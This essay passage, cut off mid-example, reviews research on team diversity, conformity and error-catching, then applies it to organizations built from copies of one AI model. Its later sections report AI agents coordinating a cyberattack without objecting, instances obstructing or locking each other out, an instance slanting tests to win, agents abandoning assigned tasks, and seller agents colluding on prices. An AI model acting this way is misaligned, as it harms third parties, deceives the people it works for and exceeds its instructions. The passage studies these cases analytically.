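If the charity replaces two of its five bookkeeping graduates with a nurse and a retired tax inspector, the inspector may check budgets differently and so spot the double-counted grant. But the three remaining graduates may trust each other more than they trust the newcomers, talk in their own jargon and stop listening to the inspector.

Psychologists call the first effect information elaboration, which means exchanging, discussing and combining what members know. The second comes from social categorization, people's habit of sorting colleagues into "us" and "them". Researchers mostly studied the two separately until 2004, when van Knippenberg and colleagues combined them in one model. Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* that, in this model, bias between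 subgroups reduces elaboration, so a divided team can't use the extra knowledge it has.

The first effect should help with shared blind spots, because the inspector brings a method the others lack. The second could worsen or reduce conformity failures. A newcomer who feels like an outsider may keep quiet, or may care less about the graduates' approval and object more freely. The graduates may also check a stranger's claims more carefully than a friend's. Wallrich and colleagues mention a suggestion that communication barriers can improve a discussion by forcing people to state their unspoken assumptions.

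### Meta-analyses from 2007 to 2021

Meta-analyses in this field pool the results of many studies, usually to estimate the average correlation between how diverse teams are and how well they perform. A correlation of 1 means performance rises with diversity in a perfectly straight line, 0 means the two have no linear relationship, and −1 means performance falls in a perfectly straight line as diversity rises. A 95 percent interval gives the range of average correlations that fit the data reasonably well.

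*The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) pooled 78 correlations from 35 studies. *Getting specific about demographic diversity variable and team performance relationships* (Bell, Villado and colleagues, 2011) pooled 323 from 92 studies, and *Defying conventional wisdom* (van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) pooled 612 from 146 studies. *The Relationship Between Team Deep‐Level Diversity and Team Performance* (Triana, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined differences in personality, values and culture, using 280 correlations from 24,425 teams. The table uses figures compiled for *Composition considerations for fluid teams* (Driskell, Funke and colleagues, 2024).

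| Meta-analysis | Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Job-related | .13 | .06 to .19 |
| 2007 | Demographic | −.01 | −.09 to .08 |
| 2011 | Functional background, such as sales or engineering | .10 | .04 to .15 |
| 2011 | Race | −.11 | −.14 to −.05 |
| 2011 | Sex | −.06 | −.09 to −.02 |
| 2011 | Age | −.03 | −.06 to .01 |
| 2012 | Job-related | .05 | .01 to .08 |
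| 2012 | Demographic | −.02 | −.04 to .01 |
| 2021 | Personality, values and culture | −.01 | −.03 to .01 |

(The 2007 figures are for the quality of a team's work, not the quantity.)

The claim that demographic diversity hurts teams is doubtful, although for years people usually read such figures as showing that it does and that job-related diversity helps. Bell and colleagues found the negative correlation for race only in studies of real workplaces, where it was −.13. In laboratory studies it was .02, with an interval from −.03 to .08. If racial diversity itself made teams work badly, some of the harm should have appeared in the laboratory too, although laboratory groups may not last long enough for serious divisions to form.

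Part of the gap may come from biased raters who give mixed teams lower marks for equally good work. Van Dijk and colleagues found that ethnic diversity had a correlation of −.16 with performance when leaders outside the team rated it, but −.01 when it was measured objectively, such as by sales. The ethnic makeup of the occupation also seems to matter. Joshi and Roh, in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (2009), pooled 39 studies and found that ethnic diversity had a correlation of −.07 with performance in mostly white occupations and .11 in balanced ones.

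Averages near zero could also occur if the two predicted effects cancelled each other out. Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor tested this in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, using 218 studies of 37,192 teams and one statistical model that included both effects and six kinds of diversity. Only one of the twelve links from diversity to elaboration or categorization was statistically significant. Ethnic diversity had a correlation of −.07 with elaboration, whereas the theory predicts a positive correlation.

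In *It's about the process, not the product* (2024), Traylor, Dinh and colleagues analyzed 406 correlations covering 38,304 teams and reached a slightly different result. They found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorization, but found no support for a link with elaboration. The two results can be reconciled because Reineke and colleagues had only 11 studies of ethnic diversity and categorization, with an interval from −.02 to .13, so they could have missed a small effect. Neither analysis supports the idea that demographic diversity brings a large gain in information that division then cancels out.

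Division itself does seem to matter. Reineke and colleagues found a correlation of −.58 between categorization and elaboration, meaning that divided teams exchanged much less information. Because few studies had measured categorization directly, the researchers mostly used low cohesion or weak commitment to the team as a substitute. Their result therefore fits better with Carrie Leana's experiment, in which classmates withheld fewer facts than strangers did, than with Janis's warning about cohesion. However, many of the figures come from questionnaires completed by team members, who may rate everything about their team more highly if they like it.

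Triana and colleagues found more harm from differences beneath the surface, which had a correlation of .12 with conflict and −.10 with good teamwork, such as cooperation. For differences in values alone, the correlation with good teamwork was −.26. This is a problem for anyone hoping to improve error correction by recruiting people with different values. A member with other priorities may scrutinize a plan more closely, as the manager of the charity's sports programme might have done, but the others may find that member harder to work with.

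### The registered report of 2024

Wallrich and colleagues tried to settle the question with a much larger analysis. They wrote it as a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed and accepted their hypotheses and methods before they collected their data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and publish the most attractive one. They also decided in advance that an average correlation smaller than .1 would be too small to matter, and tested whether the true average was below .1. A standard significance test would have shown only whether it differed from zero.

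The researchers searched in 13 languages, reviewed an estimated 50,000 different sources and kept 615 reports with 2,638 correlations. The teams had between 3 and 25 members. The researchers excluded most student teams but kept those that did something like run an actual start-up. About a third of the studies came from the United States and a fifth from China, and 43 percent of the data concerned top management teams.

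| Kind of diversity | Correlations | Average | 95% interval | Range of the middle 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | .014 | .001 to .026 | −.178 to .205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | .020 | .001 to .039 | −.171 to .212 |
| Job-related | 786 | .042 | .025 to .058 | −.150 to .233 |
| All | 2,638 | .024 | .015 to .033 | −.167 to .215 |

All three averages are positive but clearly below .1. Squaring .042 gives .0018, so even job-related diversity accounts for less than a fifth of 1 percent of the variation in performance. Suppose a manager repeatedly picks two teams at random and bets that the one with more job-related diversity performs better. If diversity and performance both follow bell curves, the chance of winning is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. The manager would win about 513 bets in 1,000, compared with 532 if the correlation were .1.

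The correlations vary widely around their averages, as the last column of the table shows. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with that spread, about 44 percent of them are negative, and around half are either above .1 or below −.1. Diversity might therefore make a real difference in many situations, and Wallrich and colleagues tried to work out which ones.

None of the factors the researchers had planned to test explained as much as 5 percent of the variation in results. The average correlation was higher for research and development teams (.058) than for other teams (.020), and it was also higher for results that involved creativity or innovation. Cognitive and job-related diversity had a better record on more complex tasks, but demographic diversity did not. Diversity also had a slightly better record in countries where people are less deferential to authority. This may be because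 junior members there find it easier to say what they know, but countries differ in many other ways. How long a team had existed and how closely its members had to work together made no clear difference.

The analysis couldn't test one of the most relevant conditions, psychological safety, which is members' belief that they can object or admit a mistake without being punished. Very few studies had reported it, and all of those found it to be high. The best available meta-analysis therefore can't show whether diversity helps more when conformity is weak.

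Wallrich and colleagues checked for publication bias in two ways. The first was to compare small and large studies. If journals reject unimpressive results, small studies tend to be published only when they find large effects. Studies of demographic and job-related diversity showed no such pattern, and for cognitive diversity, larger studies found larger positive correlations. The second check estimated how many results were missing. It suggested that only about a third of the expected significant negative correlations for demographic diversity had been published, although the interval around that estimate was wide, from 13 to 73 percent. The average correlation of .014 may therefore be slightly too high.

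Correlations were larger in articles that set out to test the effects of diversity than in those that reported it only as background information, so individual papers would probably give a reader a more favorable impression than the averages do. When Wallrich and colleagues removed 63 correlations from 23 papers with reporting errors, the averages changed by .003 at most, but the average for demographic diversity was no longer statistically significant.

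The old contrast between helpful job-related diversity and harmful demographic diversity looks even weaker after this work. When Wallrich and colleagues used only objective measures of performance, both kinds of diversity had an average correlation of .025 with performance. Nearly all the data are correlational, however, so the link may arise because successful teams attract a wider range of people, or because well-run companies have both diverse teams and good results. Still, a strong effect of diversity should have produced a visible correlation unless something else hid it.

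Of the correlations this analysis classed as "cognitive", 32 percent concerned members' level of education, 28 percent concerned the subject of their degrees, and most of the others concerned personality, values or intelligence. A degree is only a rough guide to the differences in problem-solving that Hong and Page had in mind. If the charity had sent a school-leaver and a professor on the same bookkeeping course, the committee would have scored as more diverse and still missed the double-counted grant. The small average for "cognitive diversity" is therefore weak evidence against Hong and Page's idea, but better evidence against the belief that employers can get the benefit by mixing the categories that appear on CVs.

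### The collective intelligence factor

In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues proposed that groups have a general ability, much as individuals have general intelligence. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation in scores. That factor correlated only weakly (.15) with members' average intelligence, and more strongly with how evenly members took turns speaking and how well they read emotions in photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test.

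A group's share of women doesn't measure its diversity, since an all-female group has the highest possible share and no diversity of sex. People still often cite the experiment's finding about women as evidence for diversity. The experiment suggested that a group's habits of discussion matter more than its members' intelligence. If so, that is important for conformity failures, because a member who gets no turn to speak can't report a mistake.

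In one of two re-examinations published in 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed the published data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak, and that the factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also used simulations to show that a few groups making very little effort could produce a similar pattern, because those groups would do badly on every task and their scores would seem to have a common cause.

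Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and neither the number of women nor turn-taking had the predicted effect. Their results support the idea that groups differ in general ability, but suggest that this ability comes mainly from having clever members.

Christoph Riedl, Woolley and three others replied in 2021 with data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together again predicted it better than individual skill did. The share of women still mattered, through the same skill at reading other people. This is by far the largest body of data on the question, but Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone had also proposed the original theory. The general factor has replicated, at least in work by its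 proposers. The claim that members' intelligence counts for little failed in the independent test, so it remains in dispute.

### McKinsey's reports on diversity and profit

The consulting firm McKinsey published reports in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023 that linked the racial and ethnic diversity of large companies' executives to higher profits. *Discernment matters even more* (2024), a critical commentary, quotes the 2023 report's claim that the business case for diversity is "the strongest it has been since we've been tracking".

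Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, repeated the test with the companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at the end of 2019. Using McKinsey's measures, they found no statistically significant relationship between diversity and operating profit as a share of revenue. An earlier version, *Diversity matters/delivers/wins revisited in S&P 500 firms* (2021), also found no statistically significant relationship between diversity and sales growth.

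Green and Hand failed to replicate McKinsey's result, but their study was not an exact replication, because McKinsey had chosen its own set of companies from around the world. Green says in *Study Challenges Claim That Business Benefits From “Diversity”* (2024), an article on the conservative website Legal Insurrection, that the international sample or a different way of classifying executives might explain the discrepancy. He adds that nobody can tell unless McKinsey shares its data or more of its methods. With about 500 firms, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about .09 in either direction, so Green and Hand's result doesn't rule out a small link.

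The timing is a more serious problem. Hand told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that McKinsey measured profits over three or four years and executives' diversity only at the end of that period. Even if the correlation is real, it can't show that diversity came first. Green thinks that profitable firms had more time and money to spend on becoming diverse. Wallrich and colleagues provide a broader check, since much of their data came from top management teams. They found an average correlation of .011 between diversity and companies' financial performance (interval −.001 to .023).

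### Mock juries and price bubbles

Two well-known experiments bear more directly on how groups catch mistakes. In both, the researchers assigned people to groups instead of comparing existing teams, which makes it easier to tell what caused the differences.

Samuel Sommers published the first of these studies in 2006. He showed about 30 six-person mock juries in Michigan a video of the trial of a black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two black members. The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-white juries, and discussed more of the facts. They also made about four factual errors each, compared with about seven for the all-white juries.

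White jurors mentioned more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on mixed juries, so Black jurors did not account for all of the mixed juries' better performance. White jurors on mixed juries were also less inclined to convict before the discussion began, so merely expecting to deliberate in a mixed group may have made them think more carefully, at least about a case in which race was an obvious issue.

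The all-white juries left about 2.5 errors uncorrected on average and the mixed juries about 1.4, which was roughly a third of the errors each made. The mixed juries were therefore no better at correcting errors, and ended up with fewer because they made fewer. An experiment that recorded only the final number of errors could not have shown whether the mixed juries made fewer errors or corrected more of them.

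Sheen Levine and colleagues reported the second experiment in 2014. They had 180 people in Texas and Singapore trade shares for real money in markets of six. Participants could see the others in their market while they waited, then traded by computer without talking. In some markets everyone had the same ethnicity, and in others at least one trader had a different ethnicity from the rest. Prices in the mixed markets were 58 percent closer to the shares' true value. Traders in the uniform markets were more willing to accept inflated prices, their errors were more strongly correlated, and prices crashed harder when a bubble burst.

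A trader's ethnicity gave no information about what the shares were worth, so better information can't explain why the mixed markets did better. Levine and colleagues argue that people place too much confidence in the judgement of others like themselves, and that being in a mixed group makes them more sceptical. The Bosniak students behaved similarly, conforming more to supposed fellow Bosniaks than to supposed Serbs. On this account, ethnic diversity reduces conformity but doesn't prevent a mistake that every trader would make alone.

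Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. Thirty juries and 30 markets are also small samples, because the members of a group influence each other and each group therefore counts as a single observation for most purposes. The results are plausible and deserve another test, but they are much weaker evidence than the meta-analyses.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Thatcher and Patel, since retracted, found that teams did worse if they could split along several lines at once, for instance if all the engineers were older men and all the designers younger women. The correlation with performance was −.14. Van Dijk and colleagues' estimate for the same kind of split was −.06, with an interval from −.17 to .05, so it isn't clear that such splits reduce performance at all.

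### Average performance and rare mistakes

Most of this research measures how well teams do overall. Reinert and colleagues reviewed 172 studies of what happens inside diverse teams. In those studies, 61 percent of the effectiveness measures concerned performance, and most of the rest concerned members' behaviour or feelings. About 60 percent of the measures came from surveys and only 15 percent from objective task scores. In a typical study, a manager or the members themselves rate how good the team is.

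Such a rating can easily fail to reflect a team's ability to catch a serious mistake. Two finance committees might each approve 50 budgets and handle 49 equally well, but only one notices a double-counted grant in the last budget. Their average scores will be almost the same. The committee that missed the error may even get a better rating, because its meetings are shorter and friendlier and nobody yet knows that the money is missing.

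To measure error correction, researchers have to plant a mistake, or at least know the right answer, and then record whether anyone noticed the mistake, mentioned it and persuaded the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues came close with a pilot-selection task that had a known right answer. Few studies of working teams have done this, so the small correlations found in such teams don't show whether diversity helps them catch errors.

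The data also include no team as uniform as a set of copies of one AI model. Five male accountants of the same age, with the same degree and years of service, would score zero on most of the usual measures of diversity. But unlike instances of one model, they would still differ in background. They would have had different teachers and employers, and one of them might once have missed a double-counted grant.

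This makes it risky to extend the nearly flat average relationship between diversity and performance in human teams to an organization of copies. Wallrich and colleagues think it implausible that every increase in diversity has the same effect, and they mention that the benefits might shrink as a team becomes more varied. If so, the first few differences between members would help the most, and every human team already has those.

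## The argument over organizations made of AI copies, 2016–2026

Several writers have treated the sameness of copies mainly as an advantage. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described a future economy of "ems", computer simulations of particular people's brains. A new copy of an em starts with the same memories and mental habits as the original, and the two then have separate experiences. An employer can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Employers usually copy whole teams together.

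Hanson, an economist, calls all the copies of one person a clan. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families, but this closeness could make mistakes harder to correct. To stay united, clans discourage their members from arguing or competing. Ems also favour their own clans, which can make expert advice unreliable, so they need strong policies against favouritism. Ems flatter their bosses more than most people do now, and criticize them less.

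The work teams Hanson describes are partly protected from shared blind spots because their members have different sources of information and styles of thinking. Copies of one person think alike, so such a team would have to draw on several clans. Hanson also expects ems to use decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen if an organization made a given decision. Someone who knows of a flaw in the plan can then make money from it, even if the news is unwelcome. An organization built from one AI model is more like a clan than a mixed team. In *Help Me Imagine*, a blog post about living among groups of copies of oneself, Hanson notes that you might learn nothing more from an exact copy that does exactly the same things.

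In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined a company run entirely by AI models that can do almost anything people can. His main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally supervise 200,000 employees. In Patel's version, copies of an AI Pichai replace 30,000 middle managers, and everything they do follows from "a single coherent vision". The company can copy its best engineers and teams, and whatever one copy learns can reach all the others. It also avoids the principal–agent problem, in which employees look after their own interests instead of their employer's. Patel, who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, was only 25 percent sure that it was roughly right.

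The essay does not discuss what would happen if every copy of the AI Pichai made the same mistake. A central AI could simulate thousands of strategies before choosing one, but the simulations might repeat its false assumptions. Patel relies more on the market, arguing that profits and losses give a company slow but unbiased feedback on its plans. That feedback would reveal some shared blind spots, much as a low bank balance in October would reveal the charity's double-counted grant, but only after the company had acted on the mistake.

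All the members of Patel's company would pursue the same goals. Economists have studied how shared and conflicting goals affect what people report and how hard they look for evidence.

### Why a shared goal encourages honest reports

Suppose the manager of the charity's youth programme knows how much money it needs next year. The committee knows only that the figure is between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. The committee wants to pay exactly what the programme needs, but the manager would like $10,000 more.

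If the committee believed whatever figure it heard, the manager would add $10,000. The committee would learn to subtract $10,000, and the manager would then add more. An exact figure is therefore worthless, but a vague report can still be honest. If the manager says only "low" for a need below $30,000 and "high" for anything above it, the committee pays the middle of each range, $15,000 or $65,000. A manager who needs $20,000 would like $30,000, which is closer to $15,000 than to $65,000, so he or she truthfully says "low". At a need of exactly $30,000, the manager would like $40,000, which is halfway between the two payments, and has no reason to prefer either word.

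This is a simple case of the model in Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which someone with private information advises a decision-maker. The more similar their preferences are, the more information the advice can convey. The table gives the results for this example. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Extra money the manager wants | Most categories the manager can report honestly | Typical error in the budget |
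|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | $0 |
| $2,000 | 5 | $8,100 |
| $10,000 | 2 | $17,600 |
| $25,000 or more | 1 (no information) | $28,900 |

Copies that share a goal belong in the top row. An instance that checks the youth programme's accounts has no reason to exaggerate its needs to the instance that sets the budget.

Copies also have no careers to protect. Concern for reputation can distort advice even when everyone wants the same result. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) mentions a model of experts who have the same preferences but may follow earlier speakers because they care about how able they look. Copies may still fail to speak up, though, because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a model may learn from this that people like agreement.

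The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of organizations whose members have no conflicts of interest. Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. For example, Maria might set the youth programme's budget after seeing the bank statements, while Tom decides how many children to admit after seeing the applications. Each needs some of what the other knows. The theory deals with who should decide what, who should receive which information, and what rule each member should follow. Because the members' interests don't conflict, it can leave out the problem of getting them to be honest.

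This nearly describes an organization of copies, including the common beliefs. But common beliefs can be wrong. The graduates of the bookkeeping course could have shared everything they knew and still counted the grant twice. The youth programme's manager knows the right figure from the start and only has to decide whether to reveal it. These theories give good reasons to expect copies to report the mistakes they notice, but no reason to expect them to notice more mistakes.

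### Why rivals search harder

Now suppose the charity is deciding whether to expand its sports programme, shrink it or leave it alone. There may be a good argument for expanding it and another for shrinking it. Anyone who looks for either argument has a 40 percent chance of finding it. If the committee hears only one of the arguments, it will follow it. If it hears both or neither, it will leave the programme alone.

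The committee hires an investigator but can't verify how thorough the search was, so it pays a bonus if the programme changes. An investigator who looks for only one of the arguments has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. Looking for both raises the chance to only 48 percent, because the committee will change nothing if both arguments turn up, so the extra work is hardly worthwhile. If the chance of finding each argument were 50 percent or more, no bonus would make looking for both worthwhile.

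In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) used this kind of reasoning to explain why courts have a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. As Beniers and colleagues put it, conflicting pieces of information cancel each other out, so a lone investigator who finds both is no better off than one who finds neither. The charity could instead hire one advocate for expansion and another for cuts, and pay each only if the committee chooses that advocate's side. If both search, each has a 24 percent chance of a bonus, while an advocate who does nothing has none. In this example, getting both sides investigated costs the committee, on average, a third of what it would have to pay the lone investigator.

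The argument depends on searchers disliking effort and the committee being unable to check their work. The manager of an organization of copies can tell an instance to investigate both sides and then read the record of what it did, which removes much of the need for bonuses. The organization still needs rivals if an instance tends to stop looking once it has a plausible answer. A model might learn to do this if its training rewards finished answers more than thorough searches.

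*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same result as the decision maker but may start with a different opinion about how to get it. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence and can hide it but not fake it. An adviser with a different opinion looks harder, partly to try to change the decision maker's mind and partly because the decision maker will assume that an adviser who reports nothing is hiding something. But this adviser will also sometimes hide evidence against their own opinion.

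Che and Kartik concluded that the decision maker should choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little, because slight disagreement encourages the adviser to search more and leads to very little concealment. The decision maker also has to keep control of the decision, since an adviser who can decide alone has nobody to persuade. On this account, similarity of opinion, rather than of goals, weakens the search for evidence. A company could therefore give all its copies the same goal but different documents, so that they form different views of a plan. Opinions that come from the model's training would be harder to vary, because every copy has them.

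A psychological theory gives another reason to value disagreement. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that the function of human reasoning is to persuade others and to judge their arguments. On this view, people easily find reasons for what they already believe and are stricter with other people's arguments. Someone reasoning alone, or with people who agree, tends to become more certain. When people disagree, each has a motive to find the weak points in the other's case.

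The Wilson Quarterly (2011) cites a hard logic test on which people working alone got about 10 percent of the answers right and groups got 80 percent. If each member had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding an answer alone, a group would need 16 members for an 80 percent chance of including someone who could. Unless the groups were that large, discussion must have led people to answers that none of them would have found alone.

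It is unclear how much of this applies to copies. One instance can criticize another's argument, but it would often have made the same argument itself. Mercier and Sperber's explanation also depends on how human communication evolved. Models have learned from a vast amount of human argument, but that doesn't show that they judge other instances' reasoning more strictly than their own.

### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

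Suppose the charity uses an organization of copies to run the youth programme and tells it to lower the cost per child. If one copy counts a grant twice, that is a mistake about means, because a false budget makes the goal harder to reach. The other copies have a good reason to report the mistake if they notice it.

Another copy proposes dropping the children who use wheelchairs because their transport is expensive. This would lower the cost per child, as the charity asked. The mistake is in the goal. All the copies might foresee what will happen to these children, and each might say so if asked, but they have no reason to object, because nothing in the goal makes the plan wrong. This differs from a conformity failure, in which members hold back doubts, and from a shared blind spot in the usual sense, in which they all fail to see a fact.

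Human organizations often have people who apply a different standard. A bookkeeper whose nephew uses a wheelchair might refuse to process the change or tell a newspaper. The employer would see that as a principal–agent problem. Removing the problem would stop employees from enriching themselves at the expense of Patel's company, but the company would also lose people who might refuse to carry out a harmful instruction.

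The line between means and ends depends on how the copies interpret the goal. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy new shoes without mentioning limits such as size and budget. Similarly, copies that understood "lower the cost per child" as part of helping children could reject the plan as a bad means to that wider end. The charity would then depend on the copies understanding its wider purpose correctly, and would face the same problem again if they all got it wrong.

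The market is a poor check on mistaken goals. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but dropping expensive passengers may be profitable. Patel concedes that an automated company would have a more severe principal–agent problem with its shareholders, who would know almost nothing about its work while its AI managers knew everything. The conflict of interest would be between the company and its shareholders instead of within the company. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the copies' reports to shareholders would become less informative if their shared goal differed from the shareholders'. In a human company, a dissatisfied executive might tell the board what was going on, but a copy that fully shared the company's goal would have no reason to.

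Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working toward a common goal produced more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. This could be because each agent saw only part of the job, rather than because the agents shared a goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI described how a group of its agents had coordinated a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) says there is currently no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. Anderson also points out that the agents probably found the group only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task. Their apparent failure to object is therefore weak evidence of how a less selective group of agents would have behaved.

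### Janis's conditions among copies

Janis thought groupthink required cohesion. Hanson's ems would have plenty of it, since they are copies of people and are loyal to their clans. Instances of a language model have no such ties, so on Janis's theory they should be less prone to groupthink than Kennedy's advisers were.

The structural conditions apply more easily. An instance sees only the information that its software supplies, so a manager can cut it off from outsiders without meaning to. A directive leader is also easy to create. In many systems one instance divides up the work and writes instructions for the others, and those instructions may reveal the plan it prefers. Patel's company would have a central AI directing all the copies. The system's designer determines whether the copies make decisions methodically. Software can force every instance to list alternatives before it sees the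 leader's plan, which is easier than getting a president's advisers to do so.

Copies meet the condition of a shared background more completely than any human group could, because their training was identical. Whether they meet the condition of stress is harder to judge, because an instance can face a deadline, or a task for which it sees no better option than the leader's, without necessarily reacting as a frightened adviser would.

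Research on human groups found better evidence for the effects of leadership and procedure on groupthink than for those of cohesion or stress. An organization of copies could easily have the kinds of leadership and procedures that contribute to groupthink, so its members might consider too few alternatives even if they felt no loyalty to each other. If copies deferred to each other, the cause would more likely be informational influence or a habit learned in training than the emotional needs Janis described. Experiments can measure how often they defer.

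### Copies with incompatible tasks

Everything so far assumes that copies would share a goal. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave three instances of one Claude model the same piece of software, written in Python. Each had to rewrite it in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. The instances started with no information about each other. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

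With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were deliberately impeding them, and began to obstruct each other. The models differed in how the conflict ended:

- With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force, when one instance locked the others out, or never reached a settlement. Dozens of runs were still unresolved after four hours.
- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most runs reached a settlement within two hours.
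- With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, which all three instances had to accept.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one instance locked out the others before they agreed on a truce. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force more quickly.

Identical weights therefore don't guarantee identical goals, and the people who assign tasks to the copies partly decide whether their goals agree. The experiment doesn't show whether copies with compatible tasks would correct each other's mistakes, because the instances were pursuing their own goals rather than judging a shared plan.

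It does show that opposing goals don't guarantee different reasoning. The instances wanted different outcomes, but they all mistook colleagues with conflicting instructions for saboteurs. An outsider who knew about all three tasks could have corrected them in a sentence.

Some instances of Mythos 5 proposed a contest to see which programming language made the software run fastest. In one run, the instance working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. Like the youth programme's manager, it had a reason to slant the evidence. Rust won, which settled the dispute, but the other two instances abandoned the tasks they had been instructed to do.

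Copies with competing interests can also collude when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Human sellers also collude, so identical training may not be the cause. Even so, a company that assigned two copies to argue opposite sides would have to check that they were actually opposing each other.

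Shared goals didn't make cooperation automatic either. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made many conflicting changes and abandoned a large share of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, which gave it little occasion to examine the others' work. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked in shared files and also had a high rate of accepted changes. These results don't much resemble the effortless coordination that Patel expects, although Patel was writing about more advanced systems.

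Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will stop writing detailed roles for each agent and instead train instances to divide up work and settle conflicts themselves. Such training should reduce the obstruction that Anthropic observed, but it could also make agents too ready to go along with each other. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents during the Hugging Face attack.

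## How often AI models make the same mistakes, 2024–2026

Agents that tend to go along with each other can still catch a mistake if one of them notices it and speaks up. In an organization of copies, the chance that any of them notices depends on how often all the copies make the same mistake. Researchers have measured this overlap between different models since 2024, and more recently between copies of one model.

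### Counting shared wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both get them right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Researchers therefore usually compare answers only on questions that both models get wrong. Suppose two models miss the same 90 questions on a test with four options per question. If they picked among the three wrong options at random, they would choose the same one about 30 times. If they do so 54 times, their overlap is 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance.

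In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) applied this method to 37 models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that every pair agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Bradley also asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, without the passages the questions were about. On three of the nine, it gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, so random sampling gives copies of a model almost no variety on questions like these.

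The chance rate assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. This is rarely true of a well-written test, so part of the overlap comes from the questions. The test can also contain errors. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions had a mistaken answer key or more than one correct option.

### Different models

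Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of test results, covering 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a larger set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 in the smaller. Accurate models also shared more wrong answers with each other, even when they came from different companies.

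This matters when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models and found that the graders overrated weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. A model grading a copy of itself should be especially prone to this.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The researchers give no chance rate for this figure, so it isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60 percent. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

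Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is a little too harsh. The average model scored about 75 percent, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so it would be useful to someone who didn't know which model was best. But 15 independent voters with the same scores would have produced a correct majority about 98 percent of the time, so the shared errors made the vote considerably less accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the researchers' inference that the group collectively knew the answers. With four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

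Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models hadn't received, or on a court ruling issued after their training. All the models lacked the same fact in those cases, and giving them the document would probably have fixed many of the errors.

Comparing models two at a time can hide how often a whole group fails. In this example, two committees each check four budgets that contain a mistake, and the table shows which members miss the mistake.

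| | Budget A | Budget B | Budget C | Budget D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First committee | Maria and Tom | Maria and Priya | Tom and Priya | Nobody |
| Second committee | All three | Maria | Tom | Priya |

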